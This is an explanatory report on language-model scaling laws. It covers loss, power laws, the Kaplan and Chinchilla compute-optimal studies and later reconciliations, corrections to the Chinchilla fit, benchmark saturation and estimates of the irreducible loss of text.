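# Scaling laws, performance on text tasks and the saturation of benchmarks

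## Background: how language models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of their progress has come from scale, meaning bigger models, more training text and more computation. As scale grows, the models predict text better, and the improvement follows smooth, fairly simple curves.

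Most people want a language model to answer questions correctly, translate paragraphs or write working programs, rather than predict text for its own sake. Researchers use fixed tests to find out whether a model can do these tasks. This raises two questions. Does performance on text tasks improve with scale as predictably as prediction does? And do the best models all end up scoring near the top of a test while they are still improving?

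### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. The usual method, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" shortens the string to "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" leaves "ede", so eight characters have become three symbols. On real text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of a hundred or so characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, with a single token for most common words.

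*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To write text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it.

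Nearly all leading models compute these probabilities with a Transformer, a neural network made of many similar layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers that represent a token using the numbers that represent the tokens before it. Learned weights determine how much each earlier token counts. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities.

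### Parameters, data and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In the few years before, the largest Transformer language models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion. Training runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its predicted probabilities for the next token with the actual one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable.

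Most training text comes from the web. For GPT-3, filtered pages from the public archive Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix. Wikipedia supplied only 3 billion tokens, but Brown and colleagues considered it high quality and trained the model on it more than three times. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in total. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion. They also cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, training will need all the human-written text on the web, about 3,100 trillion tokens.

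Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, and a short rule gives a good estimate of it. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put training at about 6 operations per parameter per token. (They leave out the parameters that merely store a representation of each token and position, because the trends come out cleaner without them.)

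For GPT-3 the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about ten years. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the number of training tokens, and this trade-off is behind much of the work on scaling.

### Loss

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. Suppose a text reads "The committee postponed the vote", and the model gave "vote" a probability of 0.05 based on the preceding words. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. It would be 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, 6.9 nats at 0.001, and zero only at a probability of 1.

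A model's loss on a text is the average of its losses on the individual tokens. A loss of 3.0 is like choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, because a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.05 every time would have a loss of about 3.0 nats. This effective number of choices is called perplexity, and it equals e raised to the power of the loss. Because the loss is an average, very different predictions can produce the same value. For example, a model that gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.005 also averages about 3.0 nats, though the first token was easy to predict and the second was almost entirely unexpected.

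The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in turn, and logarithms turn products into sums. A lower average loss on a text means exactly that the model gave the whole text a higher probability. Loss is used instead of a simpler count of how often the model's top choice was right because many sentences have several good continuations. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, adds that nearly every system would have had an extremely high error rate by that count for much of the field's history.

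Blind guessing over Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would give a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, or 3.02 nats, on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text older than the modern internet. The previous record without task-specific training was 35.8, or 3.58 nats. The improvement of about half a nat cut the effective number of choices by more than 40%.

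Models' losses can be compared only if the models are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens, and none of them trained on that text. A model could get a low loss on its training text by memorizing it, so Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing. Legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and a tokenizer that cuts words into smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more predictions, which lowers the average loss per token.

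### Power laws

A power law relates two quantities so that multiplying one by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. The formula is y = A × x^(−α), where x might be the compute and y the loss, and researchers fit the constants A and α to measurements. The exponent α sets how fast y falls as x grows.

If α = 0.1, which is close to the exponents for language models, every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Increasing x from a million to ten million cuts y by 21%, and so does increasing it from a billion to ten billion, although the second increase is a thousand times larger in absolute terms. Halving y takes about a thousandfold increase in x.

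On ordinary axes, a power law y = Ax^(−α) drops steeply and then seems to flatten. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α log x, a straight line with slope −α. A power law is therefore a straight line on axes where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, and a ruler is enough to extend it to a bigger model.

Loss cannot fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable, so many fits add a constant floor: loss = floor + A × x^(−α). Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that only the part above the floor is straight on logarithmic axes, and that a wrong guess at the floor distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that fitting a power law is not generally the same as drawing a line through points on a log-log plot. The paper also compares power laws with exponential curves, which level off much faster. When the amount of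 data varied, the power laws had a mean squared error 50 to 100 times smaller.

A scaling law is a fitted formula of this sort, though "law" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. Zhao calls such formulas empirical regularities that hold over a controlled family of experiments. The constants may change if the data mixture, the tokenizer or the training method changes.

### Benchmarks and scoring rules

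A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) also requires in its definition that a community of researchers adopt the data and metric together as its shared way of comparing methods. The scoring rule deserves as much attention as the questions because it determines what a percentage score means.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. The examiner can ask the model to name an option, or can compute the probability the model gives each option and take the highest, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. A long answer tends to have a lower total probability than a short one because more numbers are multiplied together to get it, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared probabilities per token. On three benchmarks they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability without the question, which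 offsets the advantage of common phrases.

Every multiple-choice test has a chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Scores are meaningful only relative to this level. On a four-option test, a model that scores 40% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

When a model has to write its own answer to a question, the strictest scoring rule is exact match. The answer must match the reference, usually after some cleanup of capitals and punctuation, so a correct answer in unexpected words can count as wrong. The F1 score is more lenient and gives partial credit for words that the two answers share. Random guessing scores close to zero on these questions, because a random string of words almost never matches the reference.

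Examiners can mark programming tasks by running the model's program on a set of tests and counting it as correct if it passes them all, however the code is written. The result depends on how thorough the tests are and how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Making ten attempts uses ten times as much test-time compute, which is the computation spent while the model answers rather than while it trains.

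### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

A newly trained model continues text. It has been given no instructions about the format of any test, and there are two common ways to get test answers from it.

Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them with correct answers, and so changes the parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters alone. The examiner puts some solved examples into the input, follows them with the unsolved one, and lets the model continue the pattern. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into its input limit of 2,048 tokens. With one example the method is called one-shot, and with an instruction alone it is zero-shot. (The chat systems that the public uses have gone through further training after the first stage, with fine-tuning and with rewards for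 answers that people prefer, so they need fewer examples to follow a format.)

The choice between these methods can change a score considerably. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. It made errors partly because nothing in the input showed that the missing word was the last one, so it also assigned probability to words that would have continued the sentence. When Brown and colleagues recast the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises with several solved examples, accuracy rose to 86.4%. With a single example it was 72.5%, lower than with none. The few-shot format also lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

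A model fine-tuned on thousands of items from one benchmark may pick up quirks of that benchmark, and Brown and colleagues warn that its score can then exaggerate its ability at the underlying task. A fine-tuned model's record score and a few-shot score on the same questions therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

### The limit of a test and the limit of a model

A benchmark with 1,000 questions has a maximum score of 1,000, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. Models can't reach the best possible prediction loss as easily. Suppose three models give the right option of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. All three get full marks, but their losses would be 0.51, 0.11 and 0.01 nats, so they still differ widely by that measure. If the same happens on nearly every question, the test can no longer rank the models, which is roughly what researchers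 mean by saturation. Zhao notes more generally that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the loss continues to improve.

When scores stop rising well below the maximum, the test still has room to show improvement. The models may lack the ability it measures, or the prompt may fail to bring it out. Scores on LAMBADA once levelled off in this way. Shortly before GPT-3, doubling model size had raised the record by only 1.5 points, and some researchers concluded that larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat that record by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. Model size and prompting had caused the earlier plateau.

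## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

Researchers found as early as 2001 that language systems improve as a power law in the amount of training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured similar curves for Transformers, varying model size and training compute as well as data. Their results influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, a larger study concluded that those models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

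### The experiments of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for posts, as a rough sign that readers had found the page worthwhile. The training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to the whole collection of almost 23 billion, and the models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These parameter counts leave out embedding parameters, which represent tokens and positions, and the omission later turned out to matter.

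Most runs made 250,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of about 524,000 tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or about six passes over the full collection.

A Transformer with a given number of parameters can have a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and found that the loss changed by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide, so they could describe a model's size by its parameter count alone. The type of network made more difference. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

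The trend also held outside WebText2, which was collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. When Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2 as the models grew.

### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws for how loss falls with model size, data and compute. Each law applies when the other two factors are plentiful.

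| What holds the model back | Fitted law for the loss L | Effect of doubling it | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower loss | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower loss | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, C_min | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C_min)^0.050 | 3% lower loss | about 1 million times |

L is the loss in nats per token on held-out text. The large constant in each formula is the value of N, D or C_min at which the loss would be exactly 1 nat. The constant depends on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, so it has no fundamental meaning. The first formula gives a loss of 88,000^0.076, or 2.38 nats, for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.25 nats for one with 2 billion.

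C_min is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute a run needs also depends on its batch size. Large batches let many processors work in parallel and finish sooner, but beyond a certain size they waste operations. Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size for nearly all their runs, so C_min is their estimate of the minimum compute each run would have needed with a small batch. Without this adjustment, the exponent was 0.057.

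The compute law covered eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law six and the data law a little over two. None of the curves showed signs of bending within those ranges. But Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

### Predictable and diminishing returns

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats. By the compute law, ten times the compute lowers this by about 11%, to 2.67. A hundred times the compute gives 2.38, and a thousand times gives 2.12. The effective number of choices per token falls from 20 to 14.5, then 10.8, then 8.4.

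The returns are predictable, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, but they diminish. The three drops are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26 nats, and each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Per operation, the third tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than a hundredth as much as the first. A developer can therefore predict quite accurately how much the next large model will lower the loss and still decide that it isn't worth the money.

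### Model size and data together

In practice both the model and the training set are finite. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are the matching constants. One term in the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the data grows. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the formula turns back into the law for parameters alone. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted all four constants at once, α_N stayed at 0.076 and α_D came out at 0.103, slightly higher than in the separate fit.

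With those constants (N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³), going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.77 to 2.37 nats. On 220 million tokens, the same increase lowers it only from 3.28 to 3.22. The larger model has too little text to learn from and starts to overfit, meaning it fits its training text at the expense of new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid this penalty.

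The formula did not fit the runs on the smallest training set, where a full pass over the data took only 40 updates. The paper justifies the formula's form partly on theoretical grounds that it calls speculative, and it presents the close fit to the other runs as the best argument for the formula.

### How to spend a fixed compute budget

Compute-optimal training is the split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss.

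Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, so they recommended training a very large model and stopping early, when its loss was about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of that value. According to the fitted laws, stopping at 10% instead of 2% requires a model 2.7 times as large to reach the same loss, but uses 65% less compute.

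The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of data as C^0.27. With 10 times the compute, the best model is therefore about 5 times as large and trained on about twice as much data. With 1,000 times the compute, it is about 155 times as large and trained on about 6.5 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They also noted that the compute trend must eventually break down, because the data would grow too slowly to sustain it.

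Developers took the advice and made their models larger while barely changing the amount of training text. Gopher, a model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) studied the same question with more than 400 models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many models in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million.

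"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and find which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best model size and amount of data both grew as C^0.50. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models were limited by their size and larger ones used up the budget after too few tokens. This method gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data.

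They also fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor, known as the irreducible loss. A / N^α is the extra loss from finite model size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from finite training.

The best split of compute between model size and data follows from this formula and the approximation C ≈ 6ND. With compute fixed, a model 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the decrease from extra parameters equals the increase from fewer tokens, which happens when αA / N^α = βB / D^β. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the data as C^(α/(α+β)). Both exponents would be one half if α and β were equal, but the fitted values gave 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data.

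All three estimates imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. If the compute budget grows a hundredfold, the model and its training text should each grow roughly tenfold. For a model the size of GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

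Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. Its average on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, was 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less computation for each answer.

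The comparison was not perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. But they also ran a smaller comparison between two models with the same proportions, each trained with 10²¹ operations. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, beat the one with 4.7 billion, close to the size the 2020 formula gave.

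### Why the two studies disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 for the same quantity are too far apart to be noise. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on one long schedule, so a run they judged partway through had hardly begun the final phase, in which the loss drops. This would make short runs look worse than they had to be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related explanation, that the 2020 study relied on the early part of training.

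Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead traced most of the gap between the two laws to Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters from model size. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be nearly all of a small one's. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 100,000 other parameters has about 2.3 million in total, and a model with 12 million others has about 23 million. A tenfold increase in total size therefore looks like a 120-fold increase when embeddings are left out.

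Suppose the larger model also trains on ten times as much text. The true compute has risen 100-fold and the size tenfold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. By the 2020 count, compute has risen 1,200-fold and size 120-fold for the same models, which gives an exponent of about 0.68.

To check this across the whole range of model sizes in the 2020 study, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models. When they analyzed the curves without the embeddings, the exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters. For these, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

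Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did over 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, roughly the scale of the original study. They started close to the 2020 setup and corrected it one step at a time, on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step.

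| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and optimizer, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

(The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and lowered it when they adjusted for batch size.)

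Leaving out the last layer, which produces the probabilities, understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Training starts with a warm-up, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In 2020 the warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. That was at least as long as the most efficient training run for small models, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. Small models also did badly with the large fixed batch size, because they used up their compute budgets after only a few hundred updates.

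Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.5 without any decay. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the split and probably wrong about why the earlier study had missed it. (Decay does lower the loss itself. It just doesn't change the best size of model much.)

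The two 2024 papers agree that leaving parameters out of the count was the largest single cause. Porian and colleagues give the fuller explanation, because the other paper's simulation was based on the Chinchilla formula and could not have revealed a problem with warm-up. The errors Porian and colleagues found all shrink as models grow, so a study of small models was particularly vulnerable to them.

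### Corrections to the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 paper also had an error. Its formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two estimates gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research organization Epoch AI, examined the discrepancy. The researchers did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's color.

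The original formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while the more precise value in its source files was 0.2849. Because D is around 10¹¹, dropping those digits inflates the data term by about 13%. The other cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

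Stopping early had also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, and by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The replication estimates the exponent for model size at 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. This strengthens the case for the equal split, because all three methods now agree on it.

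The corrected formula also implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its finite size adds 0.05 nats to the loss and its finite data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, both terms are about 0.08. The predicted loss falls from about 2.00 nats for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla, a small change given how visibly Chinchilla improved on benchmarks.

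In this formula, the part of the loss above the floor of 1.817 nats falls as C^(−0.178), much faster than the C^(−0.050) of the 2020 law, but the floor does not change with compute. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between model size and data, would cut the part above the floor by a third but the whole loss by less than 3%, compared with 11% under the 2020 law. Pearce and Song showed that the exponents differ mostly because the 2020 law left out embedding parameters, was fitted to smaller models and had no floor. A law without a floor fits small models well because their loss is still far above it. If the fitted floor is about right, the 11% figure is much too high for models as large as Chinchilla.

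### Larger scales and repeated data

Other teams' results also support the equal split. Besiroglu and colleagues note that Google's team found it again for PaLM 2. When Porian and colleagues extrapolated their final fit to Chinchilla's compute budget, more than 20,000 times that of the largest runs in the fit, it predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. DeepSeek found that cleaner data calls for fewer tokens per parameter, while MiniCPM's developers found that their models did best with more than 20.

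The best ratio of training tokens to parameters becomes more uncertain as the compute budget grows. At 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow it only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in their own curves, so lines fitted to their smallest, middle and largest runs gave different forecasts. The bend suggested that the best models for very large budgets would be even smaller than they had estimated.

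*Skaling* (2026) tested the formulas on runs outside the data used to fit them. On one set of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss. But its errors were about twice as large for models above the fitted size range as for models within it, and about three times as large at the farthest extrapolation. The paper's own formula cut the error for bigger models by two thirds, but at the farthest extrapolation it was hardly more accurate than the Chinchilla formula.

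The fit also depends on which runs it includes. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, so their effects can't be separated. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to runs of this kind and used them to predict the loss at other ratios. On average the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation and the 2020 formula 50%. Some of the gap came from fits in which the program never moved two of the constants from their starting values, a fault similar to the one Besiroglu and colleagues found.

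These other ratios matter in practice because many developers no longer aim for compute-optimal training. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that some developers deliberately train a small model well past that ratio so that it takes less compute to use. Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, could match Chinchilla's loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each answer would take about half as much.

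Training on more tokens per parameter requires more text, and developers who run short have to reuse what they have. The Chinchilla formula does not cover this case, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less than one full pass over the data. They did repeat some sources in the final Chinchilla run, making 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 1.24 over the largest collection of web pages.

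Kaplan and colleagues repeated data much more heavily, training their models on WebText2 for about six passes. All but the largest models showed no sign of overfitting. When they trained 300-million-parameter models on small portions of the text, the test loss usually followed the curve for unlimited data for a while and then diverged from it. Repetition therefore did little harm at first, but smaller datasets stopped being useful sooner. However, they didn't tune the standard methods for preventing overfitting to each dataset size, and said that doing so could change the results.

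Repeating data may also shift the best split. DeepSeek measured a size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, while Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its higher figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect repetition instead, because OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens and DeepSeek's larger runs probably repeated it.

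## The part of the loss that scaling cannot remove

The Chinchilla formula includes a minimum loss on text, while the 2020 laws do not. Some minimum must exist, but nobody knows in advance how high it is. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on other kinds of data, some of it simple enough that the loss visibly flattened out.

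### Images, video and mathematics

A Transformer can predict anything that comes as a sequence of tokens. Henighan and colleagues shrank about 100 million web images to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and wrote each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an 8×8 image became 192 tokens. For video, a separate network compressed each frame into 256 codes, and the models trained on clips of 16 frames. Other models trained on images paired with captions, or on computer-generated mathematics problems, for which only the characters of the answer counted toward the loss. The smallest models had about 12,000 parameters and the largest, in some domains, about 3 billion.

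One formula fitted all of these domains:

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model size or the compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the second term is the reducible loss. The table gives some of the fits, in nats per token.

| Data | Fit for model size, N | Fit for compute, C (petaflop-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 images | 3.12 + (80 / N)^0.24 | 3.13 + (1.8 × 10⁻⁸ / C)^0.19 |
| 32×32 images | 2.20 + (63 / N)^0.13 | 2.21 + (3.6 × 10⁻⁹ / C)^0.10 |
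| Video | 1.01 + (3.7 × 10⁴ / N)^0.24 | 0.95 + (2.2 × 10⁻⁵ / C)^0.14 |
| Mathematics, harder problems than in training | 0.28 + (1.1 × 10⁴ / N)^0.16 | 0.14 + (1.4 × 10⁻⁵ / C)^0.17 |
| Language (GPT-3 models) | (1.47 × 10¹⁴ / N)^0.070 | (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048 |

The first of these fits gives a reducible loss of 0.31 nats per token for a 10,000-parameter model of 8×8 images and 0.02 for a billion-parameter one. The total loss falls by 9%, from 3.43 to 3.14, while the reducible part falls by 94%. Over the 192 tokens of an image, the larger model's loss is less than 4 nats above the irreducible loss of about 600. Henighan and colleagues concluded that such a model is nearly perfect for these tiny images. According to the compute fits, getting within 1 nat per image of the irreducible loss would take about 1,900 petaflop-days for 8×8 images and 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days for 32×32 images.

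For models of images and captions, providing the image first lowered the total loss on its caption by about 8 nats. At 3.4 nats per word, a 32×32 image gave information about the caption equivalent to two or three words.

### Entropy and divergence

A model's average loss is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the loss a model would have if its probabilities matched the true ones. The KL divergence is the extra loss caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities match exactly.

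Suppose that after a certain passage the next word is "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. No model can do better, because the text itself is that unpredictable. A model that gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92 nats. The difference between the two losses, 0.22 nats, is the second model's divergence from the true distribution.

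Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as the entropy and the reducible loss as the divergence. Any model's loss is the sum of the entropy and a divergence, but their interpretation assumes that a Transformer with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute, would reproduce the true distribution exactly. If even the best possible Transformer fell short, L∞ would include the shortfall as well as the entropy. The interpretation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the last measurement. Henighan and colleagues trusted the compute fits more than the fits for model size because their largest models were still improving when training stopped.

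Two extrapolations give a partial check on the loss floor for small images. Extrapolating to unlimited compute gave 602 nats per 8×8 image, and extrapolating to unlimited data gave 599. For 16×16 images, the two estimates were about 2,023 and 2,013. The agreement makes it less likely that the floor is a fluke of curve fitting, though a weakness common to all Transformers would raise both estimates.

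Interpreting the floor as the entropy of the data can fail, as it does for mathematics problems. The question determines the answer, so the true entropy is zero, yet the fits in the table have floors of 0.28 and 0.14 nats per character. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and a model could be perfect on its training distribution and still make mistakes outside it. The floors therefore reflect a failure to generalize rather than randomness in the answers. They also differ by a factor of two, and Henighan and colleagues suspect that weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters toward zero, distorted the compute fit.

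*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports another, unexpected floor in the loss. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes the activity inside another model using a small number of active features, then tries to reconstruct that activity from them. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but the scaling law fitted substantially worse without a constant term to represent one. They guessed that some of the activity has little structure and that its reconstruction improves very slowly as the autoencoder grows. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.26 on the activity of a small GPT-2 model, but only 0.04 on pure random noise. Over a limited range of sizes, a decline that slow is hard to distinguish from a floor.

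### Where the trends for text cross

Even with results from the largest GPT-3 models, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. They fitted the loss on text with plain power laws and no floor, because the results showed no bend from which to infer where the loss would stop falling.

Kaplan and colleagues had approached the problem less directly, starting from a contradiction between their own laws. Under their rule for compute-optimal training, the amount of data grows only as about C^0.26 if the model sees each token once. If data were the only limit, the loss would then fall roughly as C^(−0.03), but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). On logarithmic axes, the two laws are straight lines with different slopes, so they must meet. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data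 law, so at least one of the laws must fail by then.

The lines met at about 10,000 petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. Small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction. Over that range of compute, the compute law gives a loss between 1.5 and 1.9 nats per token.

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a Transformer at this point may have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

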